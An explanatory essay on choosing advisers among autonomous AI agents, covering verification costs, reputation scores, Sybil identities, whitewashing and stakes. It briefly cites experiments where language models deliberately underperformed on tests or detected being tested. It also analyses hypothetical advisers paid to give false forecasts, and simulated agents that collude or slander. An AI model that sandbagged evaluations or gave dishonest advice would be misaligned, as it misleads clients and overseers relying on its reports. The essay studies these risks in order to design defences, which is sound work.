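# Choosing advisers among autonomous AI agents by reputation, track record and peer prediction

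## The problem of choosing an adviser

An autonomous AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and decides which tools to use and which other agents to consult. Other agents may give it advice, which can be a forecast, a judgement or a recommendation. For example, an agent that buys parts for a factory may want to know whether a supplier will deliver on time, and an agent that drafts a contract may want an opinion on one clause. The agent that needs the advice is the client, and the agent that supplies it is the adviser. Each has a controller, the person or organisation that runs the agent and gains from what it does. The client has to decide which adviser to rely on before it can tell whether the advice is good.

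*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how agents could trade advice. A robot is offered payment for a job nearby. Before accepting, it pays a third agent, which knows where the other robots are, for a summary that helps it judge whether the price is fair. The robot buys the summary because it cannot see where the others are, which also makes it hard to tell a good summary from a bad one. The seller might use a blockchain (a shared ledger that nobody can secretly rewrite) to prove how much information it has gathered, but this would not show whether the summary reflects that information accurately.

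### Why the client cannot simply check

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) describes a planning agent that is putting together a contract review and hands one part, a summary of the clauses on who covers whose losses, to an adviser from a public directory. The summary comes back within seconds and reads well, but it is wrong, because the adviser runs on a small, cheap model that writes fluent legal prose and loses track of which party owes what. No error message appears, and the planner copies the mistake into the finished document. Asking the adviser beforehand how good it was would have helped little, since language models judge their own competence poorly and their controllers have a reason to oversell them. A test would have helped more, but good tests are expensive, and the controller can change the model afterwards. Chains of advisers make matters worse.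 If three agents in a row are each right 85% of the time, with independent errors, the final answer is right only about 61% of the time.

The client could also check each piece of advice after receiving it. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, measured what that costs on 220 tasks that professionals in 44 occupations had drawn from their own work. By the professionals' own estimates, a task took 404 minutes on average. Reviewing a model's attempt at it took 109. For an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if the result is not good enough, the expected time is

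T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R the time for review, H the time the expert needs alone, and w the share of results worth keeping (for which they used the share that graders preferred to a human professional's work). M is only a few minutes, so the arrangement saves time when w exceeds roughly R/H, or 27%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, fell short of that: on these figures an expert would finish sooner without it. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as a person, yet with a w of 39% it would make the checking expert only 1.12 times as fast.

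Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that results improved from release to release. But even if the adviser is always right, a client that spends 109 minutes reviewing each task it could do itself in 404 minutes works at most 3.7 times as fast as it would alone, so most of the value of a very good adviser comes from not having to check its work.

An AI client reads faster than a human expert and might do the review in seconds. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, think relying on this speed is a trap. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time and on how slowly feedback arrives. They point out that people first took up chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code, whose output a person can check at a glance. Having one AI system check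 another would reduce the need for human time, but if the two have the same blind spots, the check adds little besides confidence. This argument is theoretical, and how often two systems make the same errors has to be measured.

Tasks also differ in how thoroughly anyone can check the results. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents should hand work to one another, treats verifiability as a property of the task. Mathematical proofs and programs with good tests are easy to verify, so the client need not care who produced them, while open-ended research is hard to verify. The paper recommends splitting a task until somebody can verify every piece. This suits software better than forecasts, because a client can't check on Monday whether a supplier will deliver on Friday, however finely the task is split.

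With forecasts the client can at least wait for the outcome, but it may consult the same adviser fifty more times before the first one arrives. Tomašev and colleagues propose correcting an adviser's record retroactively when errors surface long after the client has accepted the work. Some outcomes never become known. Economists use the term credence goods for services whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even afterwards, such as a car repair that may have been unnecessary. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates such markets, where the expert can use its better information against the customer, with GPT-5.1 agents in both roles. The client's own decision can also prevent it from checking a forecast. If it drops a supplier because an adviser gave that supplier a 30% chance, it will never learn whether the parts would have come.

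### Able or honest

An adviser may give bad advice because it does not know the answer, or because it knows the answer but has a reason to give another. Mittal's summariser lacked ability, and its errors were "faithful reports of mistaken beliefs". A travel agent may know the hotels very well but recommend whichever one pays it a commission. Economists call this second situation a principal–agent problem, in which one party acts for another but has interests of its own. Tomašev and colleagues think most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but expect this to change once agents work for many different owners whose aims the client does not know.

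Either explanation could account for a single wrong answer, so the client needs different evidence for each. The client can judge ability from past results if there are enough of them and the cases resemble the current one. Small samples are unreliable. An adviser that is right 70% of the time has about a 38% chance of getting at least eight of its first ten answers right, which would make it look like one that is right 80% or 90% of the time.

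A long record is much weaker evidence of honesty than of ability, because an adviser can answer a thousand small questions accurately and then lie when it is profitable. To judge honesty, the client wants to know who pays the adviser, whether its errors tend to favour the payer, and whether its advice changes when its interests change but the facts do not. Dishonesty can also make evidence of ability unreliable, since an adviser can choose how much ability to show on a test. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models, under controlled conditions, deliberately did worse on tests than they could or recognised that they were being tested.

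An agent's ability is hard to judge even when the agent is honest. *Decentralized reputation-based trust for assessing agent reliability under aggregate feedback* (Klos and La Poutré, 2004) simulates agents that always tell the truth but see distant things less accurately than near ones. Each agent combines its own observations with what others tell it, submits a set of answers, and learns only what fraction was right. Because it never learns which answers were wrong, it cannot tell directly which adviser misinformed it. The simulated agents still tracked one another's ability by spreading credit and blame across everyone who had contributed, over many rounds. The design assumes that every agent is honest, and this feedback would not distinguish an agent that lied occasionally from one that saw poorly.

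### Reputation, trust and the evidence for them

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev and colleagues, distinguishes reputation from trust, which are much the same in everyday speech. Reputation is the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, while trust is private to the client. The paper uses "trust" both for the client's degree of belief that the adviser will do the job properly and for the threshold that this belief has to reach. The client relies on the adviser when the belief clears the threshold, and it is simplest to call that decision to rely on the adviser "trust".

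How reliable an adviser needs to be depends on what the client stands to gain and lose. Suppose good advice gains the client G, bad advice costs it L, and ignoring the adviser changes nothing. If p is the probability that the advice is good, relying on it has a positive expected value when pG is larger than (1 − p)L, or when p exceeds L/(G + L). With $100 to gain and $100 to lose, this threshold is 50%. With $100 to gain and $1,900 to lose, it is 95%. An adviser that is right 90% of the time is therefore reliable enough for the first decision but not the second, so two clients can rightly make different decisions based on the same record. A client can also trust an adviser partially. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving agents with little reputation a spending cap and mandatory oversight, and relaxing both as their record grows.

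Reputation can also be wrong. The survey *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) adds a third term, trustworthiness, for the quality an adviser really has; reputation is what others collectively believe that quality to be. The two can easily differ. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent that accepts only simple, low-risk tasks will build a spotless history. A client with a hard question will learn little from that history.

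The client has three kinds of evidence about an adviser. The first is its own experience with the adviser. Nobody can forge this, but it is scarce and slow to build, and a new client has none. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, observe that most current agent systems store nothing about how others performed and treat every interaction as the first.

Another kind of evidence is what others report. Dignum and Dignum give the example of an agent buying a plane ticket for its owner. If the seller's prices are suspiciously low, the agent should know, before it pays, what happened to earlier buyers. The agents or people that report how an adviser performed are called raters. Relying on them raises the original problem again, since a rater can also be mistaken or dishonest. Klos and La Poutré therefore separate an agent's reputation for doing a task from its reputation for reporting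 on others, since a good forecaster may be careless or spiteful when judging its rivals.

The remaining kind of evidence is the adviser's own claims, which the client can compare with the outcome or, if there is none, with other advisers' reports on the same question. A claim that can't be compared with either is worth very little. The Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, two common standards by which agents list their services and call on one another, have no listing field for how often a service gives a correct result. Mittal notes that a careful adviser and a confident bluffer therefore have the same listing. Mittal argues, on conceptual grounds and without new measurements, that good advisers then earn nothing extra for their quality and eventually stop spending money on it.

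All of this would apply to human advisers as well, but software adds some difficulties. A controller can easily copy an adviser, or retire it and start another. It can also replace the model, instructions or memory behind a name overnight, so that the record describes an adviser that no longer exists. Dignum and Dignum point out that the same request to an unchanged language model may produce a sensible flight booking one day and, the next, a return flight on the last morning of the conference because the ticket was on sale. Many advisers with different names also run on the same underlying model, so five agreeing opinions may be no more informative than one.

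In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) conclude from facts like these that reputation cannot work for language-model agents at all, because it presupposes someone who persists, remembers and minds losing it. They are probably right that a bad rating does not hurt a program. But future clients can still learn from the rating as long as the program behind the name stays the same, and the controller can lose business because of it.

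### Four advisers and ninety suppliers

For example, a client plans to order parts from 90 suppliers and asks how likely each one is to deliver on time. It places all the orders, so it learns every outcome. Of the 90 suppliers, 63 deliver on time and 27 do not. The base rate, meaning how often the event happens across all cases, is 70%.

Four advisers answer. A gives 60 of the suppliers a 90% chance and the other 30 a 30% chance. B copies A's answers. C gives every supplier a 70% chance, and D gives every supplier 95% because the suppliers pay it to.

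| Adviser | Forecast | Suppliers with this forecast | Of these, delivered on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60 | 54 |
| A | 30% | 30 | 9 |
| B | same as A | 90 | 63 |
| C | 70% | 90 | 63 |
| D | 95% | 90 | 63 |

The client receives only four lists of percentages and, some weeks later, finds out which parts arrived. It does not see B copying or the payments to D.

The client has to decide which of the four to rely on. A evidently knows something about individual suppliers. B's record will be identical to A's, but B knows nothing itself and would have no basis for its forecasts if A stopped answering. C is honest, and correct about the suppliers as a group, but it can't help a client that wants to know which of them to avoid. D is hard to judge because it may be the ablest of the four and know exactly which 27 suppliers will fail, but its forecasts would look the same whether or not it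 did. D could also have a good reputation. If 90 clients each asked it about a different supplier, 63 of them would see a confident forecast come true and might well recommend it.

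## Identity and the cost of starting again

Once the 90 deliveries are in, a client that kept D's forecasts can see that D promised 95% but only 70% of the suppliers delivered on time. The client can drop D and warn others. This hurts D's controller only if the controller needs to keep using D's name. If registering an agent costs almost nothing, the controller can retire D and offer the same forecasts under a new name the next day, still paid by the same suppliers. D's record is still accurate, but it describes an agent that clients can no longer hire.

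### Whitewashing and Sybil identities

Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analysed the practice without using the term. *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (Feldman, Papadimitriou and Chuang, 2006) applied the term to users of file-sharing networks. Friedman and Resnick took their examples from the early internet. One woman told an online group for people with eating disorders a false story about her illness and an abusive boyfriend. After the group found her out, she joined others, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, and later claimed to be dying of AIDS. The auction site eBay carried users' feedback over when they changed their names, but anyone could register again with another email address and start with no feedback.

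A controller can also run several identities at once and present them as independent. These are called Sybil identities, after *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002). If D's controller registers four more advisers that also answer 95%, five of the client's eight advisers will give that answer. Sybil identities can also distort ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that on one agent registry, discarding suspected Sybil ratings left many agents with no rating.

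Douceur was thinking of computer networks that keep copies of a file on several machines for safety, which is useless if one machine poses as all of them. He asked whether a participant could detect this without help from a trusted authority. Two identities can prove that they are separate only by doing something a single machine could not, such as each solving a hard puzzle within the same few seconds. But this test measures computing power, so if the weakest honest participant has one machine, an attacker with a thousand can pass as a thousand participants. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time, or one machine can take it repeatedly under different names. Having existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. If five members must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker that gets five false identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others.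 Douceur concluded that in a large network only a central authority can rule out Sybil identities under realistic conditions.

### Why honest newcomers pay

In each round of Friedman and Resnick's model, players meet in random pairs and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheaters get nothing. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, while the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name did in earlier rounds. After every round, a fixed share of the players leaves and new players replace them.

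If players can't change their names, cooperation is easy to maintain. A player who cheats gains 1 point, then loses 2 when the next partner cheats in return. If players can change names freely, a cheat can return under a new name as a newcomer, so trusting newcomers would make cheating profitable in every round. The players could instead agree that everyone stops cooperating as soon as anyone cheats. This would deter them all from cheating, but a single malicious player, or one honest player who pressed the wrong key, would end cooperation for everyone.

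Under a more robust convention, newcomers cooperate with established players, who cheat them in some rounds. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of rounds so that a cheat who plans to return under a new name expects to lose the point it just gained. Honest newcomers are treated the same way because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

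The dues lower the average payoff by α/(2 − α) points per player per round, where α is the share of players who leave. Full cooperation would bring 1 point, so the loss is about 5% when a tenth leave and 11% when a fifth do. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium does appreciably better. Any equilibrium has to make established players sufficiently better off than newcomers, or players would gain by cheating and returning as newcomers. Letting established players take from newcomers creates this gap with the smallest overall loss, since the established player receives part of what the newcomer loses.

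Those losses are small because a cheat in this game gains only a point and a newcomer becomes established after one good round. If a single theft were worth many rounds of honest work, the dues would have to be much larger. To a client, a new adviser as good as A looks the same as D's controller under another name, so it may have to sell its forecasts cheaply, or give them away, until enough outcomes are known. Friedman and Resnick report similar customs among people: eBay sellers might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and in online card trading the person without a reputation had to send the first card. If a good adviser decides the wait isn't worth it, the client loses too.

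### When cheating pays

For example, suppose an honest agent earns 1 per period and has a discount factor of 0.95, meaning that it values a payment in the next period at 95% of the same payment now. Its current and future earnings are worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20. It could instead cheat once and start again under a new name, losing ten periods of earnings, including the current one, before earning 1 per period again. Those later earnings are worth 0.95¹⁰ × 20, or 11.97, now. Cheating is therefore more profitable if the gain from it exceeds 8.03 plus any direct cost of setting up the new identity.

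| Periods of earnings lost | Value of the restart | Cheating pays if the haul exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 11.97 | 8.03 |
| 50 | 1.54 | 18.46 |
| All (no return) | 0 | 20.00 |

A controller that profits from cheating once can cheat again. With a haul of 9 and no setup cost, staying honest is worth 20, cheating once is worth 20.97, and cheating every time the business has recovered is worth 22.43. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists this pattern of building a reputation and then exploiting it among the standard attacks, and calls it "oscillation".

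In this example the earnings and the haul are fixed numbers. In practice both depend on how much business the agent attracts, and *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this dependence. It describes a reputation by two numbers between 0 and 1: the level F, which measures how good the ratings are, and the maturity M, which measures how much evidence supports them. An agent with five perfect ratings has a high F and a low M. F and M together determine v(F, M), the volume of business that clients entrust to the agent. In the numerical work v is the square root of F × M, so an agent with a level of 0.9 attracts a volume of 0.3 if its maturity is 0.1, and 0.9 if its maturity is 0.9.

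In each period the agent chooses between two courses. If it stays honest, it earns a fee f on every unit of business, pays a cost c for the quality of its work, and carries its updated reputation into the next period. If it cheats, it takes a share θ of the business in its hands, pays a reset cost K, and continues from a worse reputation, which may be that of a new name. Leaving stakes aside for the moment, cheating pays when

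θv − K + βV(restart) > fv − c + βV(honest)

where β is the discount factor and V is what the agent can expect to earn from a given reputation onwards. Gatta and colleagues take β to be closer to 1 the more often clients arrive.

A better reputation increases v, which appears on both sides, so the agent has more future fees to lose but also more to steal today. To see which effect is larger, Gatta and colleagues consider the limiting case in which reputation hardly changes from one period to the next. Effort then makes no difference to the score, and an honest agent collects fv in every period, which is worth fv/(1 − β). A better reputation therefore makes cheating more tempting if θ is larger than f/(1 − β), and less tempting if θ is smaller.

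In one of their settings, a cheat can take 70% of the business, the fee is 6%, β is 0.9, the reset cost is 0.05, and a new name attracts a volume of only 0.01. For an agent with volume v, which is at most 1, all future fees are worth 0.6v, while the theft brings in 0.7v. Stealing therefore gains the agent 0.1v, which exceeds the reset cost minus the value of the restart (0.05 − 0.0054) when v is above about 0.45. An agent stays honest until it attracts nearly half the possible business, and then does better by stealing. If β were 0.95, the future fees would be worth 1.2v and stealing would never pay, so the result is very sensitive to how long the controller expects to stay in business.

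Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically, without assuming that reputation stays constant. When each new rating changed the reputation by only a thousandth, the results closely matched the formula. With faster updating, the results diverged from the formula, and the temptation to cheat no longer rose with reputation across the whole range. A higher discount factor narrowed the range of reputations at which cheating was worthwhile. The researchers chose the values used in these calculations, which don't measure how often real agents cheat.

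After a theft, the market can force the thief to start again under a new name or let it keep the old name with a lower score. Gatta and colleagues show that, all else being equal, the forced restart deters more, because an agent that keeps its name also keeps the long record behind it. Their full numerical solution generally gave the same result. So if a market merely averages one terrible rating into a thousand good ones, the agent's controller loses less by keeping the old name than by whitewashing.

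An adviser usually holds none of the client's money, so what it can gain by cheating is whatever somebody will pay for a false recommendation. For D, this is the suppliers' commission, which grows with the number of clients that follow D's advice. The more clients trust an adviser, the more others will pay for its recommendation.

### What the remedies cost

An entry fee directly raises the cost of starting again. In the worked example, a haul of 10 makes cheating worthwhile, and a fee of 2 for each new identity would be just enough to prevent it. But honest newcomers have to pay the fee too, and Friedman and Resnick point out that money matters more to some participants than to others. In their example, a dollar matters a hundredth as much to wealthy players as to poor ones. Cheating in their game gains a player one point, so the fee has to hurt a wealthy player by at least one point, and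 the same fee hurts a poor player by at least 100. If a tenth of the players leave each round, a poor player expects to earn at most 10 points in its entire stay, so it will not join.

A stake is money that the agent deposits and loses if it misbehaves. Honest agents get it back, which makes it fairer than a fee, though they can't use the money in the meantime. Suppose, in the setting above, that the agent must deposit 10% of the business it handles and that tying up the money costs it 3% of the deposit per period. Theft now yields 0.6v after losing the stake, and future fees are worth 0.57v. Even at the largest possible volume, the difference is too small to cover the cost of restarting, so cheating is never profitable. If the agent cared only about the current period, the stake would have to be about 61% to deter theft. Reputation and stakes therefore work well together, because the prospect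 of future business greatly reduces the stake needed.

Gatta and colleagues also found that an agent that stays honest puts less effort into its work as the required stake rises, because the locked money makes extra business less profitable. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating, and deposits that have few other uses or earn interest while locked.

Deciding when an agent should lose its stake is harder. Friedman and Resnick preferred entry fees partly because a deposit needs some central authority to judge misconduct. Judging theft may be simple, but judging advice rarely is. Of the 60 suppliers to which A gave a 90% chance of delivering, six failed, the number an honest forecaster would expect. Taking A's stake after the first failure would punish it even though its probabilities were accurate. Someone would need either a long series of outcomes or proof of the payments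 to take D's stake fairly.

A client can also limit what a new agent may handle, as with the spending caps that Tomašev and colleagues propose. This keeps the possible gain from cheating small while the agent has little to lose. Friedman and Resnick's proof implies that such slow starts waste more than dues do, because an established player benefits from a newcomer's dues, while nobody benefits from business that doesn't take place. A cap that rises with the agent's record also gives a patient cheat a reason to wait for a higher one. And clients acting separately can set the cap too high. If a hundred of them each risk only 0.1 on the same new agent, it can take 10 in total, more than the 8.03 it gives up by cheating. The cap therefore has to apply to the agent's total business, which no single client sees.

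The remaining remedy is to tie each agent to a verified controller. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this as the basic control against Sybil identities. A controller may still run many agents, but others can see that those agents share a controller, and the bad record of one can count against the next. Ruan and Zhang's *AgentCity* (2026) proposes a blockchain system in which a registrar records who is behind each agent and penalties reach a responsible human through a chain of ownership. This also partly answers Hu and colleagues' objection that a program does not mind losing its reputation, since the person or company at the end of the chain would mind.

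Everyone then depends on whoever checks the identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that certification works only if the authority ensures that each participant gets exactly one identity. This is difficult to do for people and perhaps harder for companies, because a controller can found another company. Verification also removes anonymity, which some controllers want for good reasons. For example, a firm may not want its competitors to know which suppliers its agents are asking about.

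An agent can be accountable without revealing its controller. Ford and Strauss argue that accountability usually fails online because people can throw their identities away, rather than because they are anonymous. They suggest gatherings where each attendee receives one pseudonym. Friedman and Resnick proposed a cryptographic version, the once-in-a-lifetime identifier. A player proves its true identity to an intermediary and submits a new pseudonym in scrambled form. The intermediary checks that the player has not already had one for that market, then signs the pseudonym without being able to read it. The player unscrambles it and has a signed pseudonym that nobody can trace to the player. People might still lend out their identities. The size of the market also involves a tradeoff, because using one pseudonym for everything makes a bad record hard to escape but lets others connect activities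 that the controller wants to keep separate.

### When the name stays and the agent changes

All these measures make it harder to abandon a name. A controller can also sell a name to someone else. Gatta and colleagues describe how ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, represents an agent's identity with a type of token that owners can normally transfer, and records the address that controls it. They distinguish this protocol identity from an economic identity, meaning the person or firm who would bear the consequences, and the standard provides only the protocol identity.

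In the worked example, a buyer that would otherwise have to spend ten periods building a record should be willing to pay up to 8.03 for an established one. If good names sell for 3, an agent can cheat today, buy another name, and return to full earnings in the next period. It loses one period of earnings plus the price of the name, so cheating is profitable if it brings in more than 4, compared with more than 8.03 if names can't be bought. A trade in names can therefore undo much of the protection gained by making good reputations slow to build.

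Some economic research suggests that selling names can be less harmful than it appears. An agent that is about to retire has no future business to protect, so it has an incentive to cheat in its last period. Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which the prospect of selling its name keeps such an agent honest, because a ruined name is worth nothing to a buyer. They also cite a model of his in which able sellers pass their names on to less able ones, which makes a good name less informative but not worthless. Both models involve private sales. If clients could see that a name had changed hands, they could treat its new owner as a newcomer. A good name would then be worth little to a buyer, and the retiring agent would again have nothing to lose by cheating.

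The controller may also keep the name and replace the model behind it. Ownership checks will not detect the change, and ratings will reflect it only slowly. In Gatta and colleagues' model, the reputation level after each period is (1 − λ)F + λs, where F is the previous level, s is the latest feedback and λ is the weight that feedback receives. Suppose λ is 0.01 and a controller swaps a model with average feedback of 0.9 for a cheaper one with 0.6. Fifty periods later the level is still 0.78. Putting more weight on recent ratings would reveal the change sooner, but would also make every honest agent's score fluctuate more. In the same model, agents that remain honest put in less effort as their reputation level rises, because an agent with an excellent score has little to gain from improving it, though a longer record makes effort more worthwhile.

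A client could ask the controller to declare each change of model and keep a separate record for each version. The client would need some way to check the declaration, and ERC-8004 has a registry for this kind of evidence, including proofs from the hardware on which an agent runs. But if every new version started with an empty record, a controller that switched to a better model would have to earn trust again like a newcomer. The client could more reasonably carry the old record over at a reduced weight and test the new version on a few questions with known answers. How much weight the old record deserves depends on how similarly the two versions perform, which the controller can usually judge better than the client.

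## Turning ratings into a score

Once clients can tell which agent each rating belongs to, they have to combine the ratings into a score. The obvious score, the share of good ratings, puts an adviser with one good rating out of one ahead of an adviser with 80 out of 100, even though the first may have been lucky and the second has shown that it is right about four times in five.

### The Beta score

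Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, derived a score that takes the amount of evidence into account. Suppose an adviser gives good advice with a fixed probability p, which the client does not know. Before seeing any ratings, the client treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After r good ratings and s bad ones, the plausibility of each value is proportional to pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. This curve is a Beta distribution with parameters a = r + 1 and b = s + 1, and the score is its mean:

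a/(a + b) = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

Every agent starts with a = 1 and b = 1. Each good rating adds 1 to a, and each bad rating adds 1 to b. An agent without ratings scores 0.5.

| Good ratings | Share good | Beta score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 0.79 | 0.04 |

The score moves towards the observed share of good ratings as ratings accumulate, and the standard deviation measures how uncertain p still is. A client with a lot at stake could subtract two standard deviations before comparing the score with its threshold. The adviser with 80 good ratings out of 100 would then score 0.71, and the one with 8 out of 10 only 0.51.

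A rating can also be partly good, adding 0.5 to each parameter. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to ratings of large transactions so that trivial deals do not dominate a record. They mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by rating each other favourably and making honest sales beforehand.

Adding up ratings from different raters is valid only if the ratings are independent. One more bad rating lowers the score of the adviser with 8 good ratings out of 10 from 0.75 to 0.69. If nine other raters hear about the incident behind that rating and each report it as their own, the score falls to 0.41.

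The score does not show whether an adviser copied its forecasts or what probabilities it gave, as the four advisers on the 90 suppliers illustrate. Suppose 90 clients each ask about a different supplier, and rate the advice as good if the outcome the adviser thought more likely happens. A gets 75 good ratings, 54 for suppliers it expected to deliver and 21 for suppliers it expected to fail, and scores 0.83. B copies A and gets the same score. C and D both get 63 good ratings and score 0.70, although C forecast 70% and D was paid to forecast 95%, because the ratings record only whether each forecast was right or wrong.

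### Old ratings and few ratings

The Beta score assumes that p stays the same, which may not be true of an agent whose controller can replace its model. Jøsang and Ismail therefore multiply the existing r and s by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 whenever a new rating arrives. In one of their examples, an agent gets 25 good ratings followed by 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, the score ends at 0.5. With a factor of 0.9, it drops below 0.5 after seven bad ratings and ends at 0.14. That factor also keeps r from exceeding 10, so even an agent with only good ratings levels off at a score of 11/12, or 0.92.

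Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, adapted this method for Cairn, a service where agents look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards. A rating consists of a score s, from 0 for harmful to 1 for flawless, and a weight w, which is 1 if the rater actually used the thing and 0.5 if it only inspected it. Cairn first ages the old evidence according to the number of days t since the last update:

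a ← 1 + (a − 1) × 2^(−t/3)
b ← 1 + (b − 1) × 2^(−t/3)

It then adds ws to a and w(1 − s) to b. Every three days without a new rating, half the remaining evidence disappears, which moves the agent's (a, b) back towards (1, 1).

Cairn also pulls scores that rest on few ratings towards 0.5, which statisticians call shrinkage. The amount of evidence is n = (a − 1) + (b − 1), and the confidence is c = n/(n + k), where k is 3 in the live service. The published score is

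c × a/(a + b) + (1 − c) × 0.5

For example, suppose an unrated agent receives one rating of 0 at full weight. Its parameters become (1, 2), so the mean is 1/3, or 0.33. The confidence is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, and the score is 0.25 × 0.33 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.458. A single rating, whether hostile or friendly, therefore has little effect on a newcomer's score. The three records in the table would score 0.54, 0.69 and 0.79.

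Cairn returns the confidence along with the score. Without it, an agent with no ratings would look the same as one with 50 good and 50 bad ratings, since both score 0.5. The first has a confidence of 0 and the second 0.97.

Decay helps bad agents as well as hurting good ones. An agent with two good ratings out of ten scores 0.31, and if it does nothing for six days its score recovers to 0.42 without it having to change its name. Its confidence falls at the same time, and Cairn doesn't recommend agents whose confidence is below 0.3. An agent with ten ratings drops below that level after nine days without a new one. A half-life of three days may suit a web service that can break overnight, but it is too short for forecasts whose outcomes arrive slowly. If an adviser forecasts deliveries and one outcome arrives every three weeks, each rating has almost no weight left when the next one arrives,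 and the adviser's confidence never rises much above 0.25.

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), which proposes rules for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, uses a different decay. It shrinks both parameters by the same factor, so an inactive agent keeps its mean score while the evidence behind it dwindles. This is reasonable if the agent is probably unchanged, but it can make the score unstable. At the 1% decay per round used in Johnson's simulation, an agent that stood at (9, 3) is down to about (0.45, 0.15) after 300 idle rounds, still with a mean of 0.75. A single bad rating then lowers the mean to 0.28, below the 0.33 of a newcomer with one bad rating.

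### Dishonest raters and missing evidence

Chard and colleagues tested Cairn's formula in a simulation in which agents chose one another for tasks and then rated the result. They ran it 100 times, with k set to 5 rather than 3. Honest agents always answered correctly and rated truthfully. Faulty agents sometimes answered correctly and persistent liars never did, but both rated others truthfully. Slanderers answered wrongly and rated everyone else 0. Colluders answered correctly only within their own group, and rated members 1 and outsiders 0. Camouflaged agents answered correctly for a while, then always wrongly.

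When ratings were truthful, the scores were accurate, with those of the faulty agents differing from their actual success rates by an average of 0.017. The system identified 95% of the camouflaged agents within the simulated period, and the rest when the researchers ran the simulation for longer. But once the camouflaged agents' bad ratings had decayed, other agents began using them again, got wrong answers, and had to flag them a second time.

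Slander had almost no effect when the slanderers were a clear minority. As they approached half the population, the system wrongly flagged nearly all the honest agents. Colluding groups also escaped detection once they were no longer a minority. The formula weights all raters equally, so an honest agent that receives as many slanderous 0s as truthful 1s has a mean of 0.5, the same as a stranger's. A controller that can easily register Sybil identities can create a majority by itself.

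The system's ability to identify liars also depended on how agents chose partners. Chard and colleagues measured that ability with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged agents that were liars with the share of liars that were flagged. F1 was 1.00 when agents picked partners at random and 0.94 when they picked them with a probability proportional to each partner's score. It fell to 0.07 when they used only partners with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2.

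The strict filter failed because it stopped the community from gathering more evidence about the agents it excluded. In this version of the formula, one bad rating lowers a new agent's score to 0.47. The filter then excludes the agent, nobody uses it again, and its record stays too short to show whether it is a liar or just performed badly once. F1 measures what the community learns and is a poor guide to how many wrong answers each client received. An individual client may do quite well by avoiding everyone with a low score, but it won't discover that a low-rated adviser has improved or that the rating was slander.

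Clients therefore need to keep sending some work, preferably where mistakes do little harm, to agents with low scores or none. The result for proportional choice suggests that they can still favour good agents heavily. Under Cairn's live settings, an agent needs a full-weight rating about every two and a half days to keep its confidence above 0.3. If 50 clients shared the testing, each would have to try a given agent only about once every four months, but each would prefer to leave the testing to the others.

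Bad ratings can also be hard to find once somebody has written them. Cairn lets an agent describe a task and get back tools that others used for similar work. Chard and colleagues ran 894 of these searches on Cairn's real records. The right entry was among the first five results 65% of the time overall, but only 34% of the time for entries with mostly negative ratings, compared with 72% for the rest. This happened because descriptions of failures resemble the task less closely than descriptions of successes do. A tool's absence from the results therefore doesn't show that it is safe.

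They also had a language model rate comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The resulting scores had almost no correlation (0.02) with the agents' karma points, but a correlation of 0.85 with a second model's scores. This shows that popularity on Moltbook differs from what the two models rated highly, but there was no independent measure of quality to show that the models' ratings were right.

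### Weighing the raters

A client can protect itself better by giving some raters more weight than others. Jøsang and Ismail use the rater's own reputation for this. If the rater has R good and S bad ratings, one good rating from it adds

2R/(3(S + 2) + 2R)

to the r of the agent it rates. A rater with 1,000 good ratings and no bad ones counts almost fully, one with five good and none bad counts 0.63, and one with three of each counts 0.29. A rater with no ratings counts for nothing, so freshly created Sybil identities have no influence until somebody rates them. The weakness is that an agent can do its own job well and still lie about its competitors, which is why Klos and La Poutré kept the two reputations apart.

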